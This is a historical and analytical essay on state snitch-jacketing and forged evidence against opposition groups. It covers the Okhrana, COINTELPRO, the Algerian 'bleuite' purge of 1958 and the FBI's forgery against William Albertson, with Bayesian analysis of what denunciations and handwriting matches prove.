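# How states make opposition groups suspect their own members, from Stasi Zersetzung to AI-made evidence

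## What it means to engineer suspicion, and why secretive groups are vulnerable

States have often tried to weaken opposition groups by making their members distrust one another, and a direct way to do that is to make a loyal member look like a police informer. During the Vietnam War, a draft counsellor in San Diego happened to be present when federal agents arrested one draft-law violator, and had been at a "crash pad" just before they arrested another. An FBI informer remarked at a meeting of the counsellor's centre that this was "strange", and the FBI's field office reported that the members had ostracised the counsellor completely.

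The case comes from the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a US Senate staff report on the FBI's covert programmes of that name against domestic political groups from 1956 to 1971. Both coincidences were real, and the FBI added only the inference, through an actual informant.

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, so this report uses the following definitions. An *informer* is a member or associate of a group who secretly reports on it to the state. An *infiltrator* is a state employee or agent who joins a group under a false identity. Either becomes an *agent provocateur* (literally an "inciting agent", as Chase (2017) notes) by pushing the group into acts that discredit it or expose it to arrest. *Snitch-jacketing*, which activists also call bad-jacketing, means making a loyal member appear to be an informer. *Forged evidence* is a false document, recording or file made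 by any method to pass as proof. Snitch-jacketing does not require forged evidence, since in San Diego two true facts and a remark were enough.

### Learning, provoking, dividing

In *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1979) listed a dozen general strategies governments use to hold movements back. He listed gathering information, sabotaging particular actions and encouraging internal conflict separately, but noted that a single agent provocateur can serve several ends.

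Learning about a group is the most common of these activities, and most of the others depend on it. The Okhrana, the political police of tsarist Russia, did this professionally. Victor Serge's *What everyone should know about repression* describes the Okhrana's archives, which revolutionaries obtained in 1917. Serge calls all the secret agents in them provocateurs, including those who only reported. An inspector counted 55 agents in Moscow in April 1912, 20 of them among the Social Democrats and 17 among the Socialist-Revolutionaries. Under the Okhrana's secret directive on handling agents, officers were to let a movement develop and destroy its centres when they were most active. Police who work this way benefit from trust inside the group, because an informer hears more when nobody is looking for informers.

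Provocation is an attempt to change what the group does. An infiltrator may steer a movement towards crimes its members would not otherwise have committed, which *The Invisibilities of Social Control* (1992) discusses as one way policing produces the offences it is supposed to suppress. Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (2021) describes a strike in which the American pacifist A. J. Muste investigated a man who was urging the workers to use violence, found that he was being paid to do so, and exposed him. The strikers stayed nonviolent and won. Provocation can also harm its sponsors. Evno Azef led the combat organisation of the Socialist-Revolutionary Party while reporting to the Okhrana, and helped organise the assassinations of a minister and a grand duke.

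An anonymous letter or phone call may be enough to make a group distrust itself, even if the state has no agent inside it and knows none of its secrets. Marx describes the hope behind false accusations as getting the target attacked, isolated or expelled, while also deterring recruits and bringing down leaders. Routine police work can also create suspicion. One FBI directive that Marx quotes recommended more interviews with activists of the New Left, the student and antiwar movements of the 1960s, partly to spread the idea that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The FBI also spread false rumours of informers among the Black Panthers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, called the wider practice of covertly breaking up groups and wearing down individuals *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition".

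This last aim can conflict with the first, because members who start hunting for informers may find a real one, and the police then lose a source. The police avoid this problem if the real informer is among the hunters, as in San Diego.

### Why a false charge is hard to refute

Members of an open association can answer an accusation with minutes, accounts, a diary, or witnesses who will give their names. A clandestine group trains its members not to have such evidence. Serge advised revolutionaries to write down as little as possible, to know only what was useful for them to know, and not to take offence at a comrade's silence. These rules limit the damage a real informer can do, but they also make it harder for a loyal member to answer a false charge. Someone who was across town on the night of a raid may be unable to say where without exposing somebody else, and the comrades who could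 vouch for part of the story may not know about the rest.

Secrecy also shortens the list of suspects. The San Diego centre was a nonviolent group that did draft counselling, not an underground cell. But the whereabouts of the two wanted men were a secret, and when few people know a secret, any arrest casts suspicion on them. Large open movements have a different weakness, because their national demonstrations bring strangers together, as Marx observes, "without the usual means of verifying identity", so nobody can say much for or against a newcomer.

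The accused also can't dismiss the accusation as absurd, because real informers exist, sometimes in great numbers. Serge put the number of Okhrana informers over twenty years at between 35,000 and 40,000, and gave an estimate that revolutionaries had exposed about half. One Okhrana informer, Roman Malinovsky, sat on the Bolshevik Central Committee and led the party's group in the Duma, the Russian parliament.

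The accused can still deny the charge, but guilty people do that too. Julia Serova informed on the Social Democrats from 1907 to 1910 and caused the arrest of the party's entire Petersburg committee, among others. After she was exposed, she fell into poverty and wrote begging letters to the police. With one she enclosed what she called a last letter to her husband before suicide, and she pointed out to the police chief that in it "I am still denying having worked for the police". She did not kill herself, and was soon informing again. Since a real informer could lie even in a farewell letter to her husband, a loyal member's denial, however anguished, proves very little.

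The state could say whether a suspected member is an informer, but it has reasons not to. British governments follow a policy of "neither confirm nor deny" about who their agents are, and it works only if they apply it to everyone. If a government denied every false accusation, its silence would confirm the true ones. A loyal member under suspicion therefore meets the same silence as a real agent. When officials do speak, what they say may be false. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (Lawless, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a tribunal had found that MI5, the British domestic security service, repeatedly gave "a false account" of its dealings over a man known as Agent X. MI5 had sworn that it had neither confirmed nor denied that he was its informer, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was.

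The people who judge the accusation may also be compromised. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, had an Internal Security Unit to find and punish informers, and a British Army agent code-named Stakeknife worked inside it from the late 1970s into the 1990s. Operation Kenova's *Final Report*, published in December 2025 after a nine-year police investigation, describes prosecution files that implicated Stakeknife in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports from Stakeknife and concluded that the authorities had "time and again" failed to act on them, apparently because they put protecting the agent ahead of protecting people they could have saved. According to the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the local police's Special Branch and MI5 both received reports in which Stakeknife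 disclosed a part in abducting and interrogating suspected informers whom the IRA then murdered. These findings concern the state's failure to protect people, which is different from planting false charges against them.

### The two errors

A group that hears an accusation can go wrong in two ways. It can keep an informer, or it can expel a loyal member.

Malinovsky's case shows how much a group can lose by keeping an informer. He handed over Stalin, Sverdlov and other leading Bolsheviks, had party groups arrested in Moscow and Tula, and passed the party's secret archives to the police. The Okhrana's directive noted that officers could promote an informer within the party by arresting more important members, so an informer who survives a round of arrests may gain a better position and better information, and do more damage.

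When a group expels a loyal member, it loses that person's work and often the friends who leave in protest. The expelled member loses much more, and the real informer, if there is one, stays on. Armed groups may kill the people they suspect. The IRA killed some people it wrongly took for informers, and Kenova's detectives examined about 100 killings and abductions linked to its security unit, Newsday (2025) reported. In December 1975 members of the American Indian Movement murdered Anna Mae Aquash, a fellow activist whom some of them suspected of working for the FBI. Some activists have blamed the FBI for starting that rumour, but nobody has proved it, and such suspicions can lead to killings without any state involvement.

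The two errors also differ in how easily a group discovers them. Raids and arrests tend to reveal an informer eventually, but a wrongful expulsion may never come to light. If arrests continue after the expulsion, members can conclude that they expelled the wrong person or that there was a second informer, and the second conclusion is more comfortable. Serge, who had good reason to take infiltration seriously, still warned against "the tiresome mania for seeing an informer in every passer-by".

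### What a denunciation is worth

How far should a denouncing letter move the group? Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In words: the odds that an accusation is true, after the evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often such evidence appears when an accusation is true than when it is false. Written out for a member named in a letter, with P(A | B) standing for the probability of A given B:

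P(informer | named) = P(named | informer) × P(informer) ÷ [P(named | informer) × P(informer) + P(named | loyal) × P(loyal)]

Suppose a group has 50 members and 2 of them are informers, so before any evidence each member has a 4% chance of being one. Over some period, each informer has about a 30% chance of being denounced in a letter to the group, and each loyal member has a 3% chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, but because there are 48 loyal members, the letters name an average of 1.44 loyal people and 0.6 informers. A named member therefore has about a 29% chance (0.6 ÷ 2.04) of being an informer and a 71% chance of being loyal.

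That calculation assumes that the letters come from people who know something. If the state writes them instead, it can denounce anyone it likes. If its letters name 30% of loyal members, the same share as of informers, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the probability that a named member is an informer falls back to 4%, its level before any letters arrived. If the state also shields its own agents, so that letters name only 5% of them, the group has more reason to suspect members whom no letter names, because their probability of being informers is about 5.4%, compared with about 0.7% for named members.

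| Invented case | Informers named | Loyal members named | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a named member is an informer | Loyal members expelled per informer, if the group expels everyone named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers know something | 30% | 3% | 10 | 29% | 2.4 |
| State denounces anyone | 30% | 30% | 1 | 4% | 24 |
| State also shields its agents | 5% | 30% | 1/6 | 0.7% | 144 |

Expelling everyone named makes sense only if keeping one informer does more harm than expelling the number of loyal members shown in the last column. A conspiracy whose members face execution might accept 2.4, but it is hard to think of a group that should accept 144.

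Members see the letter but not the percentages, which depend on who is writing and why. Police have also shielded their agents in practice. The Okhrana told its officers to arrest or free an agent only when they could do the same to other members of equal importance, and to ask their agents before a round of arrests whom to leave free. These rules were meant to hide agents from revolutionaries who looked for the comrade whom the police always spared.

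Additional letters strengthen the evidence only if their writers are independent. Two unconnected witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would together raise the 4% to about 81%. Two letters that one office wrote in different handwriting count as a single piece of evidence, but members may have no way to tell them from letters by two independent writers.

A group cannot protect itself by treating every denunciation as a sign of loyalty, because police who noticed the habit would start denouncing their own informers. A state that can send denunciations at will can defeat any fixed rule for judging them once it knows the rule. The Okhrana used a similar tactic to protect Nikolai Veretsky, a student who informed on the Social Democrats. When his comrades began to suspect him, the police arrested him and held him for three months, after which he went abroad to win back the revolutionaries'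 confidence.

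## Algeria, 1957 to 1959: planted evidence and the purge in Wilaya III

In 1958 a guerrilla army in the mountains east of Algiers tortured and killed hundreds of its own members because its commanders believed French intelligence had recruited them. French intelligence had recruited a few and planted evidence against others. Most of the victims were accused during the commanders' own search for other recruits.

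The National Liberation Army (ALN) was the armed wing of the National Liberation Front (FLN), which began a war for independence from France on 1 November 1954. The FLN divided Algeria into military provinces called wilayas. Wilaya III covered Kabylia, a mountainous Berber-speaking region, and Amirouche Aït Hamouda, then aged thirty, commanded it from the summer of 1957.

Amirouche's officers could easily imagine the French infiltrating their ranks, because they had successfully infiltrated French forces themselves. In 1956 French services secretly armed a force of Kabyles to fight the FLN, in an operation that the Algerian side called Oiseau bleu ("Blue Bird"). The region's leader filled the force with his own men, according to *Les grandes opérations militaires et de renseignement dans la wilaya III* (Azzoug and Djouder, 2021), a history thesis from the university of Béjaïa in Kabylia.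 These men killed traitors, passed the bodies off to the French as dead rebels, and went over to the ALN that autumn with their French weapons. *Amirouche, une vie, deux morts, un testament* (Sadi, 2011), a sympathetic biography by a Kabyle politician, recounts that on 4 February 1958 a sergeant in the French army opened the gate of his post at El Horane to the guerrillas, who carried off its arsenal on mules.

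### Captain Léger's prisoners and papers

Paul-Alain Léger, a paratroop captain who had worked for France's foreign intelligence service, ran the Groupe de renseignement et d'exploitation (intelligence and exploitation group) in Algiers. His men persuaded captured FLN members to change sides. These recruits wore workmen's blue overalls, and the name *la bleuite* combines *bleu* (blue) with *-ite*, a French ending used for illnesses.

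Azzoug and Djouder, who work from Algerian histories and veterans' testimony, date Léger's first important recruits to the end of 1957 and beginning of 1958. Two captured fighters, Safi Gandriche and Mohamed Hani, agreed to work for him, and a man named Keddour became a double agent. Then Hocine Salhi disappeared. He was one of Amirouche's closest colleagues and the political officer of Zone 4, the western part of the wilaya. Nobody had heard of an ambush or sweep that might explain his disappearance, and Amirouche went to the zone to investigate.

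The planted evidence reached Zone 4 through Roza, a young woman who had come from Algiers to join the ALN and ended up in Léger's custody. Léger told her that there were traitors in the organisation. As proof, he took a letter out of a desk drawer. It was from an FLN official at Bordj Menaïel, a town in Zone 4, and had the ALN's stamp on it. He also let her see a list of the whole command there. Roza was educated and knew the stamps and signatures of the zone's chiefs, so she could check that they looked right. Léger then released her.

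A correct stamp showed at most that the paper had once been in an ALN office, not who had written the text. An officer who employed former FLN men could probably get a stamp or have one copied. Roza's ability to check the letter made her a better target than someone who would have had to take Léger's word. The story needs some caution, since it must come either from Léger, who had reason to embellish it, or from what Roza told her interrogators. A publisher's blurb on BookBeat for *Opération Bleuite, infiltration et d'intoxication pendant la Guerre d'Algérie* gives a simpler version, in which the French drew up lists of supposed collaborators and got them to the ALN's chiefs without Roza or any other go-between.

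### An inquiry that fed itself

Roza returned to the guerrillas near Bordj Menaïel. Captain Ahcène Mahiouz, who commanded Zone 4, found her behaviour suspicious, and somebody had seen her walking in the town with Léger. Mahiouz arrested her, saying he had told Amirouche that "all these females who come from Algiers are traitors to our cause". According to Rachid Adjaoud, one of the young men who worked beside Amirouche, Roza told her interrogators that Léger had sent her with an ALN stamp. She also said she could contact the zone's intelligence lieutenant, who had worked for the French since 1947 and had handed Salhi over to Léger.

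This explained the disappearance that had brought Amirouche to the zone, and it looked like a secret the interrogators had uncovered themselves. If the same charge had come in an anonymous letter, somebody might have asked who sent it and why.

When no news came from Roza, Léger sent Keddour to find out what had happened to her. The ALN caught Keddour and tortured him until he admitted his role and described a plan to kidnap the commander of Zone 4 in January 1958, which may well refer to Salhi. They shot him on 12 June. The search had therefore caught a real informer, and Léger had lost a source because of the suspicion he had encouraged. Léger's willingness to risk Keddour suggests that he still wanted information from Zone 4 and was not only trying to spread a rumour.

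Keddour's confession was apparently mostly true, which probably made later confessions more believable. Mahiouz, nicknamed "Hacène la torture", arrested people, tortured them until they confessed and denounced others, killed them, and arrested the people they had denounced. An informer could stop the torture by naming other informers, but a loyal member knew of none and had to invent them, most easily from among people he knew. Since both would confess and name others, a confession under torture has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind about the prisoner or the people he names.

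Whether such an inquiry dies out or grows depends on how many new arrests each interrogation leads to, on average. Call that number *m*. If the inquiry starts with *k* suspects, the total number of people arrested after *n* further rounds is

k × (1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ)

If the purge starts with five suspects and *m* is 0.8, the arrests stop at about 25. If *m* is 1.5, they reach about 374 after eight further rounds and are still rising. These figures are invented. The formula does not include the number of real informers. *m* depends on how hard the interrogators press, how many people each prisoner knows, and whether anyone in authority refuses to act on a name.

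The wilaya's countermeasures raised *m*. According to Azzoug and Djouder, the command stopped all recruitment, ordered the arrest of all young people coming from Algiers, and set up an interrogation centre in the Akfadou forest. It also cancelled leave, suspended private correspondence and, after 18 June, forbade travel without a permit. Under the arrest order, a recruit from Algiers could become a suspect without anyone naming him. The restrictions on travel and letters made it harder for a prisoner to find comrades elsewhere who could vouch for him.

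On 3 August 1958 Amirouche wrote to the commanders of the other wilayas and to the FLN's executive committee that he had discovered a "monstrous plot" by the French secret services to infiltrate and destroy the ALN's staffs. He said the traitors were mostly educated people, including students, schoolchildren, doctors and teachers. The purge then spread to neighbouring Wilaya IV, where about 500 people died. Léger's agents may have been at work there too, but a sincere warning from one of the war's most admired commanders was probably more persuasive than anything Léger could forge.

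### The bodies in the Akfadou forest

The purge became public in September 1958. *400 Victims Of Massacre In East Algiers* (1958), an agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that French troops had found more than 400 burned and mutilated bodies at an abandoned rebel headquarters in Kabylia, along with whips, clubs and hatchets. Some of the dead had a Cross of Lorraine, the emblem of de Gaulle's wartime Free French, cut into their backs.

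All of this came from the French army, which changed its account. A spokesman first told reporters that the dead appeared to be Muslims from nearby villages, and that soldiers had found rebel leaflets describing the killings as punishment for treason. According to a later official announcement, all of the dead were members of Amirouche's own unit, killed for plotting to betray the rebellion. The first version resembled the massacre of villagers by an ALN unit in the Melouza district the year before, in May 1957. Sadi writes that French diplomats used those killings to present the FLN as barbaric.

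A day later, *Massacre in Algeria* (1958), in the same newspaper, reported the account of one of Amirouche's secretaries, who had asked French officers in the town of Tizi Ouzou for protection because he was under suspicion himself. He claimed that Amirouche had killed more than 700 insurgents since June, and that he himself had seen a tribunal under Amirouche have more than 80 fighters executed in one night. The French first heard of the slaughter from him, and he may also have told them where to look. They then sent 4,000 troops into the mountains. One soldier described bodies with cut throats, and others that jackals had dug up.

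A defector who needs protection has a motive to please the people protecting him, and reporters had his words only through French channels. But Algerian sources also establish that a purge took place. Amirouche announced the plot in a letter to the other commanders, and ALN veterans have written about the arrests and killings. The French reporting leaves it uncertain how many people died and how many of the bodies were fighters.

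### How many died

The estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 bodies at one site | French army, in The Press | What troops reported finding in September 1958 |
| More than 700 killed since June 1958 | Amirouche's secretary, in The Press | A defector's statement to French officers |
| Up to 488 | The historian Charles-Robert Ageron, cited by Azzoug and Djouder | Papers found on Amirouche's body in March 1959 |
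| About 1,800 | Azzoug and Djouder | They give no basis for the number |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | French officers, cited by Azzoug and Djouder | Their own estimate |
| More than 4,500 | BookBeat | No basis given |

Ageron's figures have the best foundation. They come from papers that French troops found on Amirouche's body after killing him on 28 March 1959, while he was on his way to Tunisia. According to the papers, the wilaya had tried 542 people, freed 54 and condemned 152 to death. Most of the other 336 had died under torture, and 30 officers were among the dead. Azzoug and Djouder take these numbers from Djoudi Attoumi, a veteran of Amirouche's headquarters, who took them from Ageron.

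These papers, like the press reports, passed through French hands. But a forger trying to discredit the ALN is unlikely to have chosen a total so far below what French officers were claiming. If anything, the total is too low. A list from headquarters could easily miss people whom local officers killed without a hearing. And if the army's September count was correct, some 400 of at most 488 victims already lay in one forest, which leaves fewer than 90 for the rest of the wilaya and the next six months.

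The highest figures are also hard to reconcile with the wilaya's size. One veteran put its strength before the summer of 1959 at 12,000 fighters. If 4,500 people had died in the purge, and most were fighters, the wilaya would have killed more than a quarter of its own army and still had 12,000 left. The victims included civilians, so this isn't impossible, but a toll between several hundred and about two thousand fits the evidence better.

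Algerian records might settle the question, but Hammadi and Ouari (2023) write in *Les sources d'histoire de la wilaya III*, another thesis from Béjaïa, that the national and provincial archives both refused them access. Historians of the purge therefore depend a good deal on documents the French army captured and on what survivors chose to write down.

### How much was Léger's doing

Algerian scholars often attribute the purge to France. *The French Colonial psychological war and its repercussions on the Algerian revolution* (Mohammedi, 2021) presents la bleuite as a leading example of colonial psychological warfare, which relied on rumour, propaganda and espionage. Kechich (2018), in an Algerian journal of historical studies, writes that the French planted traitors in the ALN and that Amirouche ended the plot.

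These are different claims, and the second implies that the purge mostly killed the right people. The FLN's own later decisions are evidence against that. According to Azzoug and Djouder, the FLN's executive committee examined many of the cases and dropped them after finding the accusations false, which cut interrogations and torture by 70%. Abderrahmane Mira, who took over the wilaya after Amirouche's death, ordered an end to the purge in June 1959 because he concluded that the plot did not exist.

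Distrust of educated recruits predated Léger's letter. Azzoug and Djouder describe growing pressure on the doctors and students in the mountains after Amirouche came back from Tunis in July 1957. The pressure became so strong that the wilaya's council sent all the women to Tunisia with their husbands. Mahiouz was confirming an opinion he already held when he told his men that he had been right about girls from Algiers.

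Sadi argues that the picture of Amirouche as a bloodthirsty paranoiac who hated intellectuals is largely the work of the security services of independent Algeria, whose chief, Houari Boumediene, resented the dead man's fame. Considerable evidence supports him. Amirouche used the wilaya's money to open a reception centre for students in Tunis, brought a doctor back from there to run the medical service, and filled his headquarters with men of about twenty, some of whom, as grandfathers, still wept when they spoke of him. But Sadi deliberately relied mainly on living witnesses, so his book lacks testimony from the people the purge killed. The secretary who fled to Tizi Ouzou came from that same headquarters and did not feel safe. Amirouche may well have been devoted to the students he had trained and still ready to believe the worst of strangers arriving from the city.

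Amirouche's way of running the wilaya probably made things worse. He judged his captains by results, above all the weapons they captured, and set Mahiouz to compete with a rival captain, Hmimi. A liaison officer who escorted Mahiouz to a council meeting remembered him as a schoolboy in a hurry to show his teacher that he had learned his lesson. The story is about ambushes, so it is only a guess that Mahiouz brought the same eagerness to finding traitors. Amirouche was also increasingly cut off. France had closed the Tunisian border with an electrified barrier, the Morice Line, and he suspected the leaders in Tunis, who had the authority to overrule him, of keeping back troops for a power struggle after independence.

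Léger contributed a few turned men, a letter, a list and perhaps a kidnapping. Without them the hunt would probably not have begun in Zone 4 in the first half of 1958, and it might not have begun at all. But they cannot explain the order to arrest every young arrival from Algiers, or why hundreds of prisoners died before anyone had tested the charges against them. Algerian officers made those choices, and other officers later reversed them. There is some doubt about how much credit Mira deserves for the reversal, because other accounts date the end of the purge to July 1959, when the French army launched Operation Jumelles, its major offensive against Kabylia.

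## New York, 1964: the forged informer's report against William Albertson

In the summer of 1964 the Communist Party of the United States expelled William Albertson, one of its senior officials in New York, as a police informer. Its main evidence was a two-page report to the FBI on a recent party meeting, in what looked like Albertson's handwriting. The FBI had forged it. Unlike Amirouche's officers, the party's leaders tortured nobody and had experts examine the document before they acted, but they still wrongly concluded that Albertson was an informer.

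### Choosing a victim

Albertson had belonged to the party for 35 years. According to Dickinson College's *Who was William Albertson?*, he joined in 1929 as a student at the University of Pittsburgh, which expelled him for organising rallies. He rose through the party in Pennsylvania and then New York, where he became state secretary.

In 1953 a federal jury in Pittsburgh convicted Albertson and four other Communists under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. In 1956 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a paid FBI informer who testified for the prosecution had given false testimony in other proceedings. By 1964 Albertson was back in court, fighting an order to register with the government as a party member.

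The FBI began COINTELPRO in 1956 with a programme against the Communist Party. The head of the COINTELPRO unit later told the Church Committee that Supreme Court rulings had made it "impossible to prosecute Communist Party members". The FBI could try to get the party to expel an effective organiser without needing a witness, a jury or a law that the Supreme Court would uphold.

The FBI was considering a forgery more than four years before Albertson's expulsion. Gil Green, a Communist Party leader who served five and a half years in prison after a Smith Act conviction, later obtained some 20,000 pages of FBI files. His *Forgery by Typewriter* (1984) describes letters from late 1959 in which J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, and the head of its New York office discussed which party leaders would be easiest to frame as informers. Hoover wanted a plan that "insures success and avoids embarrassment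 to the Bureau".

On 15 February 1960 the New York office asked what the FBI's laboratory could do. Hoover answered four days later that the laboratory would first need good samples of the man's handwriting. He also asked whether the man normally typed his letters or wrote them by hand, presumably because a handwritten report from someone who typed everything would look odd. Hoover said that imitating two pages of ordinary handwriting would take about 24 continuous hours. He advised against altering a typewriter to match a particular machine, which would take weeks.

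The FBI blacked out the man's name before releasing the letter, so the target in 1960 may have been someone other than Albertson. But the method and length fit the forged report that ruined him.

### Two pages in a borrowed car

The FBI matched Albertson's paper and pen as well as his handwriting. According to Dickinson College, which follows a biography of Hoover, Albertson agreed in early July 1964 to lend his car to a friend and fellow Communist, and the FBI used the loan to plant the forged report. The borrower or a passenger presumably found it. Green does not mention a car and writes only that the party's secretariat obtained the letter "under unusual circumstances".

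Because the paper was found in a car, it looked like something its owner had dropped, and the party's leaders, like the interrogators in Wilaya III, could believe they had uncovered the evidence themselves. But its location was weak evidence that it belonged to Albertson. The car had just changed hands, so both he and the friend had used it, and anyone could have opened a door while it was parked on the street.

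The New York Times reported the expulsion on 8 July. If Albertson lent the car in the first days of that month, the party found the report, had it examined, judged him and expelled him within about a week. Either the inquiry was very quick or the date given for the loan is too late.

According to Green, the secretariat had the letter examined by experts, "who said the handwriting was Albertson's", but he does not name them or describe the samples they used. He was writing twenty years later as a party official and had some reason to show that his comrades had acted carefully. But he had no reason to invent the experts in an article meant to suggest that they had been fooled.

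In 1988 the historian David Garrow, quoted by Dickinson College, wrote of the party's "knee-jerk acceptance" of the charge. If Green is right, this is unfair to the party's procedure, but it may be a fair description of its judgement. A group that expects informers may well send a document to experts and then stop asking questions once they confirm its suspicions.

### Why he could not clear himself

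Albertson denied writing the report for the rest of his life. The evidence against him was the report itself and an expert opinion that he had written it.

Albertson had faced prison for the party, and the government was still pursuing him in the courts, which should have counted in his favor. But police sometimes lock up their own agents, as the Okhrana did with Veretsky, and Communists who had spent fifteen years seeing comrades appear as prosecution witnesses would have known that a long record proved little.

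The government had spent a day or more copying Albertson's handwriting in order to destroy him, but in 1964 that explanation sounded like a desperate excuse. Alger Hiss, a former State Department official convicted of perjury in 1950 in a case about Soviet espionage, had said that his accuser forged the typewritten evidence against him, and the courts had rejected that claim. COINTELPRO was secret, even from most of the government. A statement from the FBI clearing Albertson would not have persuaded his comrades either.

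The party made the charge public without giving anyone a way to check it. The Times report, as Dickinson College quotes it, did not name the police agency Albertson had supposedly worked for. Party officials refused to comment, and the newspaper could not reach Albertson.

Albertson was 54 and had spent his whole adult life in the party. His friendships and standing depended on it, and he lost most of the people he knew. Other Communists now saw him as the kind of informer who had sent their leaders to prison, and his family had to live with that reputation too. He was still involved in the party's legal battles after his expulsion. In November 1965, in *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could not force him to register as a Communist, because registering could expose him to prosecution. The ruling was one of the party's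 most important legal victories, and it came more than a year after the party had condemned him as a police agent.

Albertson died in an accident in 1972, still trying to persuade the party that he was innocent. Dickinson College describes a car accident, while other accounts describe a fall.

### A report in the wrong file

Three years after Albertson's death, a journalist asked the FBI for documents about its efforts to disrupt white supremacist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan. The FBI also handed over an unrelated report to its officials, dated 6 January 1965, about six months after Albertson's expulsion. It said that the Communist Party had expelled a high official "through our counter-intelligence efforts". Anthony Lewis told the story in the New York Times on 29 May 1976, and Dickinson College draws on that article.

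An FBI office's claim of success does not prove that it caused the result. The Church Committee found that field offices had to report the results of their COINTELPRO actions and were told to resolve any doubt about the cause in their own favour. It also found that agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a cash award. Agents in New York could have claimed credit for an expulsion that the party had carried out for its own reasons.

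The boast is believable here because it fits the other evidence. Hoover's letter of 1960 shows that the FBI had considered forging a handwritten document for this purpose and knew how long one would take to make. Albertson's expulsion rested on a handwritten document of the length Hoover had discussed. Neither the letter nor the 1965 report would settle the matter alone, because the letter proves only that the FBI could do it and wanted to, and the report does not explain how it was done. When Green wrote about Hoover's letter in 1984, he did not mention the 1965 report and said only that he had "wondered" whether Albertson was the victim of a forgery.

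Albertson's widow, Lillie, sued the government, which paid her $170,000 in a 1989 settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Loses Suit to Socialists* reported that in 1986 a federal judge awarded $264,000 to the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist party that the FBI had investigated for 36 years. The judge found that the FBI had violated the party's rights to free speech and assembly. Lillie Albertson's settlement included no such finding, so no court ever ruled on who had ordered or carried out the forgery.

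### What a handwriting match was worth

Examiners normally compare a disputed document with writing known to be the suspect's, checking whether the letter shapes, joins, word spacing and slope agree. This works well for telling one person's natural handwriting from another's. But the FBI's forger also worked from samples of Albertson's handwriting, and was trying to reproduce the features an examiner would check.

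Suppose the examiners report a match 95% of the time when Albertson wrote the document, and 1% of the time when a stranger wrote it in their own handwriting. The likelihood ratio is then 95, which is very strong evidence that Albertson wrote it rather than a stranger. But if they also report a match 80% of the time when a skilled forger has copied his writing, the ratio against a forger is only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2.

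Nobody produces two pages in Albertson's handwriting by accident, so the stranger writing naturally was never a serious possibility. Either Albertson wrote the report or somebody imitated him. If the party's leaders began by thinking that there was a 20% chance that he had written it, the match should have moved them to

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

If they mistakenly compared Albertson with the stranger, using 0.01 instead of the second 0.80, the same calculation would give about 96%. The percentages are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because people can easily take "the handwriting is Albertson's" to mean that Albertson wrote the letter.

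The match would mean more if the examiners were good at catching forgeries. If they missed only one forgery in ten, the 20% would rise to about 70%. A copyist tends to draw letters slowly instead of writing them quickly and smoothly, which can leave shaky lines, blunt ends, retouching, or stops where a writer would not normally pause. Hoover's 24 hours for two pages is roughly fifty times as long as it takes to write them, so the technician had plenty of time to practise and throw away bad attempts. Examiners have to look for these signs deliberately, however, and it isn't clear that the party's experts did.

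The materials can also expose a forgery. The CIA's *Analysis of Suspect Documents* describes a typed letter, supposedly from a Communist, with an awkward signature in American-made ink. The letter's blue paper was sold only in Australia and New Zealand, on the other side of the world from the supposed writer. The FBI avoided this mistake by matching Albertson's pen and paper.

Nobody can say with much confidence how many forgeries of this quality examiners miss, because the ones they miss are filed as genuine. Experts' confidence is a poor guide. Ramos Feehan, the FBI examiner who testified against Hiss, later said that "forgery by typewriter is impossible", according to a commentary published with Green's article by William Reuben, who believed that Hiss was innocent. In his 1960 letter, Hoover treated such forgery as a few weeks' work. The letter shows that Feehan was wrong about what was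 possible, but not that anybody forged anything in the Hiss case. Even the theory behind handwriting identification is in dispute within the profession. The document examiner Sulner (2018) argues in *Critical Issues Affecting the Reliability and Admissibility of Handwriting Identification Opinion Evidence* that its supposed founding principles need replacing with more defensible ones.

Checking the report against Albertson's known writing could have exposed a clumsy forgery, but a match did little to rule out a good one. (AI models can now imitate handwriting from samples, which makes good forgeries easier to produce.) The party would have learned more by asking who had been in the car, and why an official with 35 years' experience of police surveillance would write a report to the FBI in longhand and leave it there.

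The report described a recent party meeting. If the description was accurate, the FBI had a source, and if Albertson was loyal, that source was another person in the room or a hidden microphone. The details that made the report convincing were therefore also a sign that the party might have a different leak, which expelling Albertson would not stop.

The party did have informers. Two brothers, Morris and Jack Childs, made nearly 60 trips to communist countries as its emissaries between 1958 and 1977, and reported to the FBI after each one, according to the CIA's *FBI Project Solo*. According to a message from the FBI (1964), Jack's Soviet contact in New York gave him a letter from the Soviet party's Central Committee that February, five months before the expulsion. By the next morning, the FBI's Chicago office had the full text and had given a copy to Morris. He thought it so important that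 he decided to take it in person to Gus Hall, the American party's leader.

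## The FBI and the Black Panthers, 1967 to 1971: false rumours about informers

The programme under which the FBI framed Albertson was the first and largest of five known as COINTELPRO. Between 1956 and 1971 FBI officials proposed 3,247 covert actions under these programmes, and headquarters approved 2,370 (73%), including 1,388 against the Communist Party. The other four programmes targeted the Socialist Workers Party from 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups from 1964, black organisations from 1967 and the New Left from 1968.

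These figures come from the Church Committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church of Idaho, which investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. An agent who wanted to send an anonymous letter normally had to tell headquarters its contents and purpose, so the committee's staff could trace many actions from proposal to reported result. Their studies fill most of the 989-page *Book III*, available as page scans from the AARC Public Library.

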